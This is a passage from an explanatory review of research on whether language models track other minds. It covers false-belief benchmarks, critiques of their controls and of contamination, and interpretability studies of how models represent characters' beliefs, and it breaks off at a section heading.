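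The model then completed two sentences. In one, Sam opens the bag and can clearly see that it is full of ____, and the right answer is popcorn. In the other, she calls a friend to say that she has just found a bag full of ____, and the right answer is chocolate.

A model could get both answers right by assuming that characters are always mistaken until they look. Kosinski therefore added three controls in which Sam is not mistaken: she looks inside before reading the label, the label is correct, or a cousin tells her what the bag contains and she believes it. He also copied all four versions with popcorn and chocolate swapped. Each task had 8 stories and 16 questions, and a model had to answer all 16 correctly to solve it.

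The June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks (90% of those with mislabelled containers and 60% of those like Sally's). GPT-3.5 and davinci-003, a late version of GPT-3, each solved 20%. The smallest and oldest models solved none.

Kosinski compares GPT-4's score to that of six-year-old children, using averages from 178 earlier studies. The comparison is rough because studies of children usually score answers less strictly. If a model's errors were independent, it would have to answer about 98% of the individual questions correctly to solve 75% of the tasks, while answering 90% correctly would solve about 20% of them. GPT-4 and davinci-003 may therefore have differed much less in the share of questions they answered correctly than in the share of tasks they solved.

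The controls made a large difference for the older model. In an early version of the study, davinci-003 had solved 90% of the tasks. Rewording them cut its score to 60%, and adding the controls cut it to 20%. The same changes lowered GPT-4's score only from 95% to 75%. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) cites Bubeck and colleagues, who concluded in 2023 that GPT-4 had "a very advanced theory of mind".

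### Eight small changes

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, responded to the early version of Kosinski's study, which had no controls. He changed two stories, each in four ways, so that the usual answer was no longer right. One was the story about Sam. In the other, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box. The table shows the probability that GPT-3.5, the best model in that version of Kosinski's study, assigned to the usual answer when asked what the character believed.

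| Change to the story | Usual answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | chocolate | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | chocolate | 98% |
| A friend has told Sam about the popcorn, and she believes it | chocolate | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | chocolate | 87% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | first place | 94% |
| The cat sits on the containers, not in them | first place | 97% |
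| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | first place | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | first place | 99% |

Some of these errors depended on the question. When Sam was delighted to find the transparent bag and the question was what she loved eating, the model gave popcorn a probability of 58%. Changing the question from what Mark thought to where he would look reduced the probability of the wrong answer from 99% to 54%.

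Ullman argues that failures like these should count for more than a high average. Suppose a machine gets 100 small multiplications right, such as 3 × 7, but can't do 213 × 261. It scores 99%, but it has probably memorised the small products rather than learned to multiply.

Kosinski replies that eight examples based on two of his 40 tasks can't show how often a model fails. He also points out that a model might understand beliefs but fail the transparent-bag story because it doesn't understand transparency. There is some evidence for this in a 2025 study by Pi and colleagues, described by Keller and Eisenmann. They found that spelling out physical implications, such as that people can see into a transparent bag, corrected many of the errors on Ullman's stories.

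Missing physical knowledge doesn't explain every case, though. A reader can work out that Sam remembers what she put in the bag, or that Mark remembers moving the cat, without knowing anything about plastic. In those stories, GPT-3.5 seems to have given the answer that fits the familiar plot.

### A wider comparison with people

In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) used five tests, which covered false beliefs, irony, hints, "strange stories" about behaviour such as misdirection, and faux pas, in which someone says something hurtful without realising it. Each model took each test 15 times in separate chats, and about 50 people took each test. Including the follow-up experiments, the study had 1,907 human participants. The table compares the models' results with people's.

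| Test | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | LLaMA2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | equal, near perfect | equal, near perfect | equal, near perfect |
| Irony | better | worse | worse |
| Hints | better | no clear difference | worse |
| Strange stories | better | no clear difference | worse |
| Faux pas | worse | worse | better |

The faux pas results were misleading for both GPT-4 and LLaMA2. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains, and her friend Lisa calls them horrible. The test question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and only "no" is scored as correct. When the GPT models got such questions wrong, they almost always answered that the story didn't give enough information, which is literally true. Strachan and colleagues then asked whether it was more likely that the speaker knew or didn't know, and GPT-4 was right every time.

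LLaMA2 had scored better than people, but possibly only because it tended to assume ignorance. To test this, the researchers wrote new stories in three versions: one suggesting that the speaker didn't know, one suggesting that the speaker did, and one giving no hint. People and GPT-4 changed their answers to match the version. LLaMA2 answered the version with no hint much as it answered the one suggesting knowledge. It also reported an offensive remark in every story, including those without one.

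### Searching for stories that a model fails

By the end of 2024, the standard stories had become too easy to separate good models from better ones. *Explore Theory-of-Mind* (Sclar, Yu and colleagues, 2024) introduces ExploreToM, a program that searches for harder stories. It builds them from simple actions, such as entering a room, moving an apple, salting it or telling someone about it. After every action, the program updates a record of where everything is, what each character believes, and what each believes about the others' beliefs. It can also add a secret observer, or a witness who is distracted by their phone. The program takes the correct answers from this record, so no language model has to judge them.

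The program extends its stories three actions at a time and prefers the ones with the lowest value of:

f(s) = g(s) + h(s)

Here g(s) is the tested model's accuracy on questions about the story s, and h(s) is lower if the story is likely to end up with the features the researchers asked for, such as a certain number of characters. Each search can test 50 partial stories.

The study's headline accuracies, 9% for GPT-4o and 0% for Llama-3.1-70B, are each model's lowest across 18 sets of permitted actions. GPT-4o scored 9% on stories in which characters move objects between containers and between rooms, and up to 77% with other sets of actions. In a random sample of 1,000 questions about the stories found for each model, GPT-4o scored 61% and Llama 57%. Those samples also included questions about what one character thinks another believes, which the search was not designed to make difficult.

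Selecting stories that a model fails lowers its score even when all the stories are equally hard. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering any question correctly, and we test it on 50 stories with five questions each, then keep only the one with the lowest score. The chance that the model got at most two questions right on that story is 95%. On new questions about the same story, it would still average 80%.

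Bad luck of this kind can't account for all of ExploreToM's results. Stories found by testing one model were also difficult for the others. GPT-4o scored 68% on those found for Llama, and Llama scored 60% on those found for GPT-4o. Errors in the answer key don't explain the results either, since a human check of 100 questions agreed with the program on 99%. The search did find kinds of short story that these models mostly got wrong, but the scores of 9% and 0% don't measure how often the models would fail on unselected stories.

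Many of the failures had little to do with beliefs. About half the questions had the same answer for every character, so a model needed only to keep track of events, which it must also do to work out who holds a false belief. The models did worse on these questions (37% for GPT-4o and 31% for Llama) than on questions where the characters' knowledge differed (58% and 49%).

### Small models scored on word probabilities

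Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, tested 41 open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download. They used 12 scenarios in 16 versions each, for a total of 192 passages. In each passage, one character puts an object in a first location and another character moves it, either in the first character's presence or behind their back. The passage ends with an unfinished sentence such as "John thinks the book is in the". For each passage, the researchers calculated:

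log odds = ln P(first location) − ln P(new location)

A positive number means the model assigns a higher probability to the first location. The number should be positive when John missed the move and negative when he saw it.

For 14 of the 41 models, the log odds shifted reliably in the right direction depending on what the character knew. The most accurate models were right on 74.5% of passages. The average was 56.4%, and guessing would give 50%. Of 613 people who each completed one passage, 82.7% answered correctly. A tenfold increase in model size was associated with a gain of about 8 percentage points in accuracy.

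These models were small, with at most about 32 billion parameters (weights) in the main analysis. The main scores were also based on the probability of a single word, with no chance for the model to reason first, so they aren't evidence of what frontier systems can do.

The study tested how much of people's performance the statistics of language could explain. No model's probabilities fully accounted for people's sensitivity to what a character knew. But both people and models were more likely to attribute a false belief after "John thinks the book is in the" than after "John looks for the book in the". The size of this effect in people was well within the range of effect sizes across the models.

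### Beliefs that change

Sally's belief in the marble story stays the same while the world changes, but people in conversation keep changing their minds, and a listener may need to remember what someone used to think. For example, an assistant explaining a new booking policy might need to know which plans a customer made under the old one.

In *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem*, Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez (2026) tested six language models on conversations in which speakers' beliefs change at planned points. In one, Alex assumes that a restaurant takes same-day bookings, then learns in the fourth turn that it requires 24 hours' notice. The models answer questions about what Alex believed before, what he believes now and when his belief changed. Other questions cover false beliefs and what one speaker thinks the other believes. The test has 5,794 questions in total, each with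 four options.

Overall accuracy ranged from 35.7% for Llama 3.2-3B to 63.3% for Llama 3.3-70B, compared with 25% for guessing. The models were good at identifying a speaker's current belief but much worse at recalling an earlier one, and larger models had the same problem. Nguyen and colleagues compare this to interference in human memory, where new information makes older information harder to retrieve.

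An ordinary false-belief task would not reveal this weakness, because the character still holds the old belief. But only 340 of the questions were about earlier beliefs, and none of the six models was a frontier model in 2026. Language models also wrote the conversations and checked the questions.

### Frontier models in 2026

*Mind the Perspective* (Lei, Hu and colleagues, June 2026) reports results for four newer models on three sets of questions. BigToM has stories like Sally's in more natural language. FANToM has conversations that people join and leave. Hi-ToM has questions about nested beliefs. A second-order question is about what one character thinks another believes, and a fourth-order question involves a chain of four characters' beliefs. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly when asked to reason step by step.

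| Model | BigToM | FANToM | Hi-ToM, first order | Hi-ToM, second order | Hi-ToM, fourth order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.0 | 88.0 | 88.8 | 60.0 | 71.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98.8 | 83.0 | 100 | 92.5 | 83.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 96.3 | 81.5 | 95.0 | 88.8 | 85.0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 93.3 | 68.8 | 93.8 | 65.0 | 58.8 |

These models make few mistakes on simple stories. Kosinski's controls were meant to detect models that always expect characters to be wrong. That habit is no longer a plausible explanation for their scores, because half of the BigToM questions were about true beliefs, and a model with that habit would have scored only 50%.

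Language models still make errors on questions about nested beliefs. Keller and Eisenmann describe how an earlier model, GPT-4, passed a second-order version of the Sally-Anne test but sometimes failed when researchers reworded it. GPT-5.4 scored 60% on second-order questions, lower than on fourth-order ones, but with 80 questions at each level the difference could be due to chance.

Lei and colleagues then gave the models a procedure called RecToM. It records the state of the world after each event. For the first character in the question, it removes everything the character couldn't observe and fills the gaps with what the character last believed. It then does the same for the next character, starting from the first character's version of events. Suppose Alice and Bob both see an apple in a box. Alice leaves, and Bob moves the apple to a drawer. In Alice's version, the apple is still in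 the box and Bob believes it is there, so the procedure's answer is that Alice thinks Bob will look in the box.

With this procedure, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 answered every Hi-ToM question correctly. When the procedure listed only the events each character had observed, without the explicit record of states, GPT-5.4's score fell to 93%. The models could therefore carry out each step but didn't reliably combine the steps by themselves. The researchers also gave them the rules for what each character could observe. For GPT-5.4, the procedure used about 11 times as much text per question as ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

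The procedure worked less well on FANToM, where scores ranged from 86.1% for Gemma 4 to 97.5% for GPT-5.4. A typical remaining error was to assume that someone who joined a conversation late knew what the others had said before they arrived.

Scores also depend heavily on how a model has to answer. *Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, October 2026) tested models on 11,117 questions from nine sets and had them reply only with the label of an option. GPT-5.6-Luna scored 70.9% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 65.4%, while GPT-3.5, from 2023, scored 71.6%. The newer models probably scored no higher because this format gives them little opportunity to use the reasoning that helps them elsewhere, not because models learned nothing about minds in three years. None of these results covers GPT-6 Astra or later models, which may do better.

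### Could the models have memorised the answers?

The Sally-Anne test appears in many articles and textbooks, so a language model could answer it from memory. For this reason, Kosinski wrote new stories, as did Strachan and colleagues. Keller and Eisenmann report that critics still considered Strachan and colleagues' results inflated, because GPT-4 had probably seen the published tests. But GPT-4 did not do significantly worse on the new items than on the published ones. However, GPT-4 scored about 10 percentage points below people on a set of questions that Chen and colleagues built from scratch in 2024.

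A false-belief story with new names and objects can still follow a familiar plot, so controls in which the character sees the object being moved are a better safeguard against memorized answers.

Training on the test itself is harder to guard against. Ullman chose not to provide a program for generating altered stories, because developers could train a model on those stories until it passed, and no one would know what the model had learned. ExploreToM later supplied such a program, and Sclar and colleagues trained a small Llama model on its stories. The model's score rose from 68% to 95% on an older set of Sally-Anne stories and from 30% to 59% on Hi-ToM, but stayed below 1% on a strict version of FANToM. Sclar and colleagues suggest that FANToM's conversations were too long for a model trained on short texts.

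BigToM, FANToM and Hi-ToM have been public since 2023, so 2026 models may have been trained on them. But memorisation can't fully explain the models' scores, because a model that had memorised Hi-ToM would not get 40% of its second-order questions wrong.

### Surface cues and tests designed for children

A model might also answer correctly by using cues that happen to go with the right answer, such as the mention of a label. Kosinski's controls and swapped versions rule out the simplest of these cues, because the same words appear in stories with different answers. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a published reply to his study, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) say researchers should also rule out learned associations. They recommend building a case gradually from many different experiments, as scientists who study animals do.

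Training on ordinary text may lead models to take a shortcut and assume that everyone knows what the reader knows. When Sclar and colleagues generated stories at random from three basic actions, at least 78% required no theory of mind, because all the characters ended up with the same beliefs. A model trained on such stories could do well by relying on that assumption.

False-belief tests may not measure the same thing in language models as in children. A child knows where the marble is and has to set that knowledge aside to say where Sally will look for it. Strachan and colleagues suggest that a language model may have no perspective of its own to suppress, so the part of the task that is hard for people may be easy for a model. A pass would then be weaker evidence of theory of mind in a model than in a child.

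Failures are also hard to interpret. Strachan and colleagues gave altered stories like Ullman's to 757 people. The GPT models did poorly, as Ullman had found, but people also failed on half of the alterations. Failing such a story therefore doesn't prove that a model has no theory of mind, since many adults fail too. People might have followed the familiar plot or overlooked a detail such as the transparent box, and the experiment couldn't distinguish these explanations. The alterations that people handled correctly are still useful for comparing models with people.

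Many studies can't compare models with people. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) found that only 17 of the studies it covered, about a third, had tested people on the same task. Stories followed by questions also test only part of what people use theory of mind for. Two studies used tasks in which models had to act. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026), GPT-5 scored higher than people and Claude Opus 4.1 scored lower. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, by Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), GPT-5 adapted to its opponents better than people did in one of two games.

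Kosinski and Ullman disagree most about what a perfect score would mean. Kosinski's early paper argued that if models pass the tests we trust for children, we should either credit the models with theory of mind or stop trusting the tests. Ullman rejects both options, because people judge a mind partly by how it produces its behaviour. For example, we ignore a recorded message that wishes us a nice day, though it would be rude to ignore a person who said the same words. He thinks the tests can be valid for children, whose minds we have reason to think work like ours, and still leave doubt about whether a machine has theory of mind.

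If Ullman is right, better stories can't settle the question, and researchers have to find out how the models arrive at their answers. The evidence so far suggests that models can answer correctly without mechanisms specific to reasoning about minds. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, found that attention heads active in false-belief stories in Qwen2.5-14B also track whether a photograph still matches the scene it shows.

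## What happens inside a language model when it tracks a belief?

Outsiders can examine activations only in open-weight models, so the models in these studies are smaller or older than the best systems of late 2026. Most of the stories are also very simple, because the experiments need pairs that differ in one respect and questions that the model reliably answers correctly.

### Reading a belief with probes

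Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, looked for representations of characters' beliefs in the language model Mistral-7B-Instruct. In one of their stories, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. Each version ends with a statement about what the pitcher contains. The researchers trained one set of probes to predict whether the statement was true, and another to predict whether Noor would believe it.

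| Did Noor see the swap? | Statement | Is it true? | Does Noor believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | almond milk | yes | yes |
| Yes | oat milk | no | no |
| No | almond milk | yes | no |
| No | oat milk | no | yes |

To predict the last column, a probe needs activations that combine whether Noor saw the swap with whether the statement is true. Either one alone goes with "yes" only half the time.

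Zhu and colleagues trained a separate probe on each attention head. Probes on many heads could identify true statements. For Noor's beliefs, most probes did no better than chance, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were more than 80% accurate.

Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, extended this to 12 models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. Probes for the facts reached 95% even in the smallest model. Probes for the character's belief reached about 80% in Llama-2-13B but only about 60% in Pythia-12B, which had trained on much less text. Further training as a chatbot raised the figure for Llama-2-7B by up to 29 percentage points. When the researchers shuffled the labels, the probes fell to chance, so the probes could not have succeeded simply by memorising arbitrary labels.

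The belief information, like the models' answers, was sensitive to wording. Adding ten random tokens before the statement lowered the belief probes' accuracy. So did specifying that the statement referred to the end of the story, which should have made the task clearer. Probes for the facts remained accurate throughout.

### Correcting answers by editing activations

Both groups then tested whether changing the activations would change the models' answers. Zhu and colleagues chose the heads with the most accurate probes and pushed their outputs in various directions. Pushing towards "the character believes this" made almost no difference, although that information could be read with probes. The direction that worked best was the one for "the character believes this, and it is false".

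Bortoletto and colleagues averaged the difference between a model's activations for correct and incorrect statements about a character's belief, then added that average to its activations while it answered new questions. This method needs no probes. The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly and the percentage of stories for which it got both versions right.

| Model | Character is right | Character is mistaken | Both versions |
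|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 95 | 33 | 31 |
| Mistral-7B, edited by Zhu and colleagues | 85 | 66 | 58 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| DeepSeek-7B, edited by Zhu and colleagues | 63 | 74 | 38 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 84 | 56 | 47 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat, edited by Bortoletto and colleagues | 97 | 94 | 91 |

The last column matters most, because an edit that simply made a model predict that characters are mistaken would raise scores in the second column and lower them in the first. This may be what happened to DeepSeek, which got hardly any more stories fully right. Mistral improved on both versions taken together, and a random edit of the same kind had little effect on it.

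The results for Llama-2-13B-chat are much better. The same edit also helped on a harder task, in which the model had to infer a belief from what the character did next, raising the share of stories it got fully right from 31% to 87%. But an average difference between correct and incorrect statements may contain a general signal for correctness as well as any signal about beliefs. The edit also improved answers to control stories in which the event changed nothing, such as one where a musician starts playing while Noor makes the coffee. Both groups drew all their stories from one dataset, BigToM.

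### Looking up who put what where

Probes and edits of this kind show that the model contains the information and that it can affect answers, but not how the model works it out. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced the steps in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers. Their stories all follow the same pattern as this example. Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model is asked what Carla believes the cup contains.

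The model tags each character, object and drink by the order in which it appears. Carla is the second character, the cup is the second object, and coffee is the second drink. It then uses these tags to look up the answer:

1. In layers 20 to 34, the activations at "Carla" and "cup" carry their tags.
2. By layers 33 to 38, the activations at "coffee" hold copies of both tags, together with the tag "second drink".
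3. By layer 34, the last position in the prompt also holds copies of the tags for Carla and the cup, because the question mentions them. Attention heads give a high weight to earlier positions with matching tags, so they find "coffee" and bring back "second drink".
4. From layer 34 to layer 52, the last position holds the tag "second drink" but not the word "coffee".
5. Between layers 52 and 56, attention heads use that tag to find the second drink and copy the word itself.

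Prakash and colleagues call each of these searches a lookback. The model makes two copies of a tag, leaves one beside the information it may need later, and uses the other to find that information. When the model reads a story before the question, any fact could turn out to be relevant, so it helps to label them all.

The best evidence for step 4 comes from copying activations between two stories. The researchers wrote a second story in which Carla and her cup come first and all the drinks are different, so that the right answer is tea. They then copied the activations at the last position from the second story into the original. When they copied from layers after 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 test cases, as it would if the activations held the word. When they copied from layers 34 to 52, it consistently answered "beer", which is the wrong answer to the original story and does not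 appear in the second. The copied activations must have carried something like "the first drink", which is beer in the original story.

In a second set of stories, the researchers added sentences about who could see whom. When asked what Bob believes is in the cup, the model should answer "unknown" if Bob can't see what Carla does and "coffee" if he can. The model seems to give the sentence about visibility its own tag and look it up when it reaches the question. Copying that sentence's activations from a "can see" story into a "can't see" story changed the answer from "unknown" to the drink, but only in layers 10 to 23. From layer 31 on, copying the activations at the question had the same effect. Between layers 24 and 31, neither change worked alone, but both together did. We would expect this if the model were matching two copies of a tag at that stage, since changing only one would break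 the match. Prakash and colleagues are less sure what this lookback retrieves, but their initial evidence suggests it is the tag of the character Bob can see.

These stories test knowledge and ignorance more than false belief. Nobody changes what is in the bottle or the cup, so no character is mistaken, and the prompt includes the rule that characters form beliefs only about what they do or see. Prakash and colleagues report that the mechanism also appears in BigToM's stories, which do include mistaken characters. The tags are not specific to minds, since Dai and colleagues had already described them in 2024 in a study of how models track objects and their attributes.

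### One slot for belief and reality

When a character is mistaken, a language model has to track both what the character believes and what is true. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) studied prompts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." Capable models answer "blue" when asked what color Anna thinks the cup is and "red" when asked what color it is. Steele and colleagues argue that the models they tested store beliefs and facts in the same form and separate them only when asked a question.

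Their method searches a model's activations for a small set of directions where swapping only the components along those directions between two prompts changes the answer. They first found directions at the colour word that controlled what the model said Anna believed. When they used the same directions on questions about reality, the effect was 87% to 95% as strong, depending on the model. The part of the activations that holds the colour therefore works the same way for beliefs and facts.

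They then looked at the end of the question. They copied a small part of the activations from a prompt about a different object and colour, such as "Ben believes the bowl is green", into a question that the model would normally answer with the fact. The answer became "blue", Anna's belief about the cup, in every case. Because it never became "green", the copied part seems to mean "answer from the belief" rather than to contain a colour. A similar part from a statement about reality switched answers from the belief to the fact. Each part had at most 28% of its normal effect when the researchers used it in place of the other, so the two are mostly separate. In OLMo-2-7B, deleting the belief part cut accuracy on questions about beliefs from 96% to 0%, while deleting random directions made almost no difference.

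In one of the models that Steele and colleagues tested, a probe identified with 100% accuracy whether a colour word came from the sentence about Anna's belief or the one about reality. The model's activations at the colour word contained this information, but not in the directions that controlled the answer.

This account is compatible with lookbacks. Anna's belief is stated outright, but a model often has to infer a belief from what a character saw. Suppose Anna paints the cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only Anna. When Steele and colleagues changed which painter Carol saw, the model's answer about Carol changed in about 99% of cases. Directions that controlled stated beliefs also controlled these inferred ones, with 74% to 97% of the effect in models without chatbot training. The researchers suggest that a lookback works out what Carol believes and puts the result in the slot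 that a stated belief would fill. They did not locate the part of the network that makes the inference. Their tests also used only a few short sentence patterns and single-word answers, nearly always colours.

Like beliefs, paintings, dreams, films, the past and hypothetical situations can differ from present reality. For example, a cup might be blue in reality and green in a painting. In a companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), Steele, Wen and Han trained directions to control one of these kinds of context, then used them on the others. On a scale where 0 is the effect of random directions and 1 is the effect on the original kind, the average effect was 0.73 for Qwen2.5-3B, 0.89 for Pythia-2.8B and 0.71 for Falcon3-3B. Results for beliefs were similar to those for the other contexts. These models are small, and the beliefs were all stated outright, so the result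 doesn't show that models infer beliefs with a shared mechanism.

### Detecting that something is out of date

Sahin and colleagues tested the inferred kind in their November 2026 study of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They wanted to separate whether a character's information is out of date from which answer is right, since a false-belief story usually changes both together.

The researchers used pairs of stories. In one, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and leaves before Bob drives it to Juniper Lane. In the other, the truck starts on Juniper Lane, and Alice watches Bob drive it to Elm Avenue. The model should answer "Elm Avenue" both times when asked where Alice would go to find the truck, but her information is out of date only in the first story. The researchers copied the output of one attention head at a time from the first story into the second. If a head carries only "Elm Avenue", copying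 its output doesn't change the answer. If it carries something like "out of date", copying it should shift the answer towards Juniper Lane, where the truck used to be.

A second kind of pair kept Alice's situation the same but swapped the streets, and this identified heads that carry the answer. A third kind changed both. The researchers measured the effect of each of the model's 1,920 heads.

For the most part, different heads handled the two jobs. Those that responded to out-of-date information were concentrated in layers 29 to 35 of 48, and those that fetched the answer in layers 36 to 46. The correlation between the two sets of effects was only 0.26. When both things changed at once, each head's effect was close to the sum of its two separate effects (correlation 0.98). The division was similar in Gemma-2-27B.

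The researchers then replaced Alice with things that have no mind. In one task, a photographer takes a picture of the truck before or after it moves, and the question is where the truck appears in the picture. The other task uses Python. If a program makes b a copy of the list a and then changes a, b keeps the old value, as Alice keeps her old belief when she misses the move. If b is another name for a, b changes too, as Alice's belief does when she watches.

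The heads that responded to Alice's out-of-date belief also responded to out-of-date photographs and variables. Across all the heads, the correlation was 0.90 between beliefs and code, 0.85 between photographs and code, and 0.76 between beliefs and photographs.

The same heads could still carry different signals in each task. To check, Sahin and colleagues chose 22 heads that mattered for beliefs and calculated how their average output differed between out-of-date and current cases in each task. They then added the difference from one task to the heads' outputs in another. The table shows how far this moved the model towards the other answer, as a percentage of the effect of the second task's own signal.

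| Questions about | Signal from beliefs | Signal from photographs | Signal from code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 100 | 111 | 75 |
| Photographs | 68 | 100 | 23 |
| Code | 36 | 39 | 100 |

The signal from photographs changed answers about beliefs slightly more than the signal from beliefs did. Transfer was weaker in most other directions, so the signals overlap but are not identical. Shuffling each signal among the 22 heads removed nearly all of its effect.

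Another experiment showed how the first group of heads influences the second. When Alice has missed the move, the later heads attend mostly to the truck's old location. The researchers took the average difference in activations between false-belief and true-belief stories and subtracted it just before those heads, which then attended more to the new location. Adding the difference in stories where Alice saw the move had the opposite effect. Sahin and colleagues suggest that this signal determines whether a lookback retrieves the old value or the current one.

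In the stories, the old location always comes first, so the signal might have indicated only the first place mentioned. In the code task, the researchers could vary the answer's position separately, and the outputs of the earlier heads matched the distinction between a copy and a second name much better than they matched any position.

The study used only three story templates and one code template, each with two possible answers and a single change. A model could handle them all with a narrow strategy that would fail in a longer story. As Sahin and colleagues acknowledge, finding a general mechanism doesn't rule out a specialised one. In people, the right temporoparietal junction, a brain region near the temple and ear, responds much more to false beliefs than to out-of-date photographs, and many neuroscientists consider it specialised for thinking about minds. The researchers found nothing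 comparable in the two models, but they looked only at attention heads that affect the answers to these short prompts.

### Evidence for shared social machinery

A mechanism might also be general across social tasks but not across all tasks. In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) asked whether models use the same mechanisms for theory of mind and for pragmatics, which is working out what speakers mean beyond their literal words, as with irony.

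Across 48 models, theory-of-mind scores and pragmatic scores had a correlation of 0.68. Models that do well on one kind of task tend to do well on others, but theory-of-mind scores predicted pragmatic scores more accurately than tests of general language ability did.

The researchers then used a method from brain research to search 20 models for units, the individual numbers in a layer's output, that responded differently to stories about mental states than to similar stories without them. For example, they compared stories about false beliefs with stories about out-of-date photographs. They set as many as 1% of the units to zero and tested the models again. Accuracy fell on both theory of mind and pragmatics tests, and it fell more than when they zeroed units that had shown no such difference. Accuracy on general language tests did not clearly fall.

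This is weaker evidence for social machinery than it may seem. On the scale of the researchers' statistical model, accuracy on theory of mind fell by 0.25, but this was only 0.06 more than in the control deletion, so most of the harm may have come from deleting units of any kind. The researchers had also predicted that the deletions would harm pragmatics more than general language ability, but the data did not clearly support this. Deleting units chosen for their response to irony and deceit, which should be the most relevant to pragmatics, did not have the predicted effect. The deletions also harmed the models' ability to track where objects are about as much as they harmed performance on the social tasks.

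That last result agrees with Sahin and colleagues' finding. One study searched for units that treat beliefs and photographs differently and the other found heads that treat them alike, but a model can contain both. Stories about beliefs also contain more people than stories about photographs, so a unit might distinguish them without helping to work out a belief.

According to Steele and colleagues, a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues found that disturbing certain sparse patterns of parameters makes models worse at theory-of-mind tasks. This would show that a model needs those parameters for the tasks, but not that they are specific to reasoning about minds. To show that they are, researchers would have to find that disturbing them leaves other abilities intact, including keeping track of objects.

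### When the ability appears during training

If tracking beliefs depends on tracking ordinary facts, models should learn to track facts first. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) tested this on saved copies of models from different points in training. The researchers used 192 passages that Trott and others published in 2023. In one, David puts wine in the garage and goes out, and Marta then moves it to the fridge. The passage ends with "David thinks the wine is in the" or "David goes to get the wine from the", and the researchers compare the probabilities the model gives to "garage" and "fridge".

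Only the two larger Olmo2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, rose above chance, and only late in their initial training. The smallest Olmo2 model never did, despite training on a huge amount of text. Neither did any of the Pythia models, some of which are as large as the successful ones but trained on about a tenth as much text. The ability therefore seems to require both a large model and a lot of training text. Steele and colleagues found a similar size threshold for inferring beliefs from what a character saw. Three models of about 3 billion parameters failed, and three of about 7 billion succeeded.

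As expected, the 13-billion-parameter model learned to report where the wine was at the start and end of the story before it learned to report David's false belief. But some of its answers were inconsistent. It was poor at identifying who first put the wine in the garage, although David's belief depends on the fact that he put it there. When the last sentence began "Marta thinks", the model gave the garage a higher probability than the fridge, even though Marta had moved the wine herself. It was more likely to make this mistake if David had missed the move.

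The word "thinks" may explain part of this. After initial training, the model answered correctly about David's false belief more often than chance only when the sentence contained "thinks". Late in training, its accuracy dropped suddenly on passages that contained "thinks" when David had seen the move. The model seems to have learned that people who "think" something are often wrong. Later training as an assistant improved its answers about false beliefs in sentences without the word, but did not remove the bias.

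### Does a general mechanism represent beliefs?

If a model uses the same attention heads to work out where Alice will look as it uses for photographs and Python lists, it is not obvious whether the model is representing her belief.

There is a good case that the language models represent beliefs, even if they use the same mechanism to track the contents of photographs. In the program that infers Nadia's beliefs about her cupboards, the belief is an ordinary variable, and the program could store the contents of a photograph in the same way. The variable represents Nadia's belief because it depends on what she has seen and affects what the program predicts she will do. By that standard, the language models also represent beliefs, at least in these short stories. Changing what Carol saw changes the answer about Carol, and changing the signal inside the model changes where it predicts Alice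 will go. Beliefs and photographs both record how things were and can become out of date, so there is no obvious reason why a model should need a separate mechanism for each.

One argument against saying that the model tracks beliefs is that beliefs, unlike photographs, combine with desires to produce actions, change when people talk to each other or draw conclusions, and belong to particular people. The signal that Sahin and colleagues found distinguishes old from current information. In a story with one relevant person and two places, that distinction is enough to get the right answer without representing whose information it is or what else it would lead that person to do. When there were two people to keep apart, as with David and Marta, the 13-billion-parameter Olmo2 model mixed them up.

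A belief should also have consistent effects on everything that depends on it. Steele and colleagues found a reason to doubt that this happens in Qwen2.5-3B, although their test did not involve beliefs. They gave the model an object's colour and a rule, such as "blue and green objects go to Anna, and red and brown ones go to Ben". One edit changed the colour the model reported in every case but never changed who it said should get the object. If beliefs work the same way, an edit might change where a model says Alice thinks the truck is without changing its other predictions about her.

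The case in favour is stronger for the narrow claim that, on simple stories, some models hold information about what a character takes to be true and use it to answer. A general mechanism can still represent beliefs, and lookbacks tie information to particular characters, so the models can represent whose belief it is. The objections count against the wider claim that this information works as a belief does in a person's life. Sahin and colleagues propose stories with at least three possible places, or with two characters who each have their own information. If editing Alice's belief in such a story changed all the predictions that depend on that belief, but none about Bob, it would be hard to describe the signal as only a marker for old information.

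## Do language models act on what they can say about other minds?

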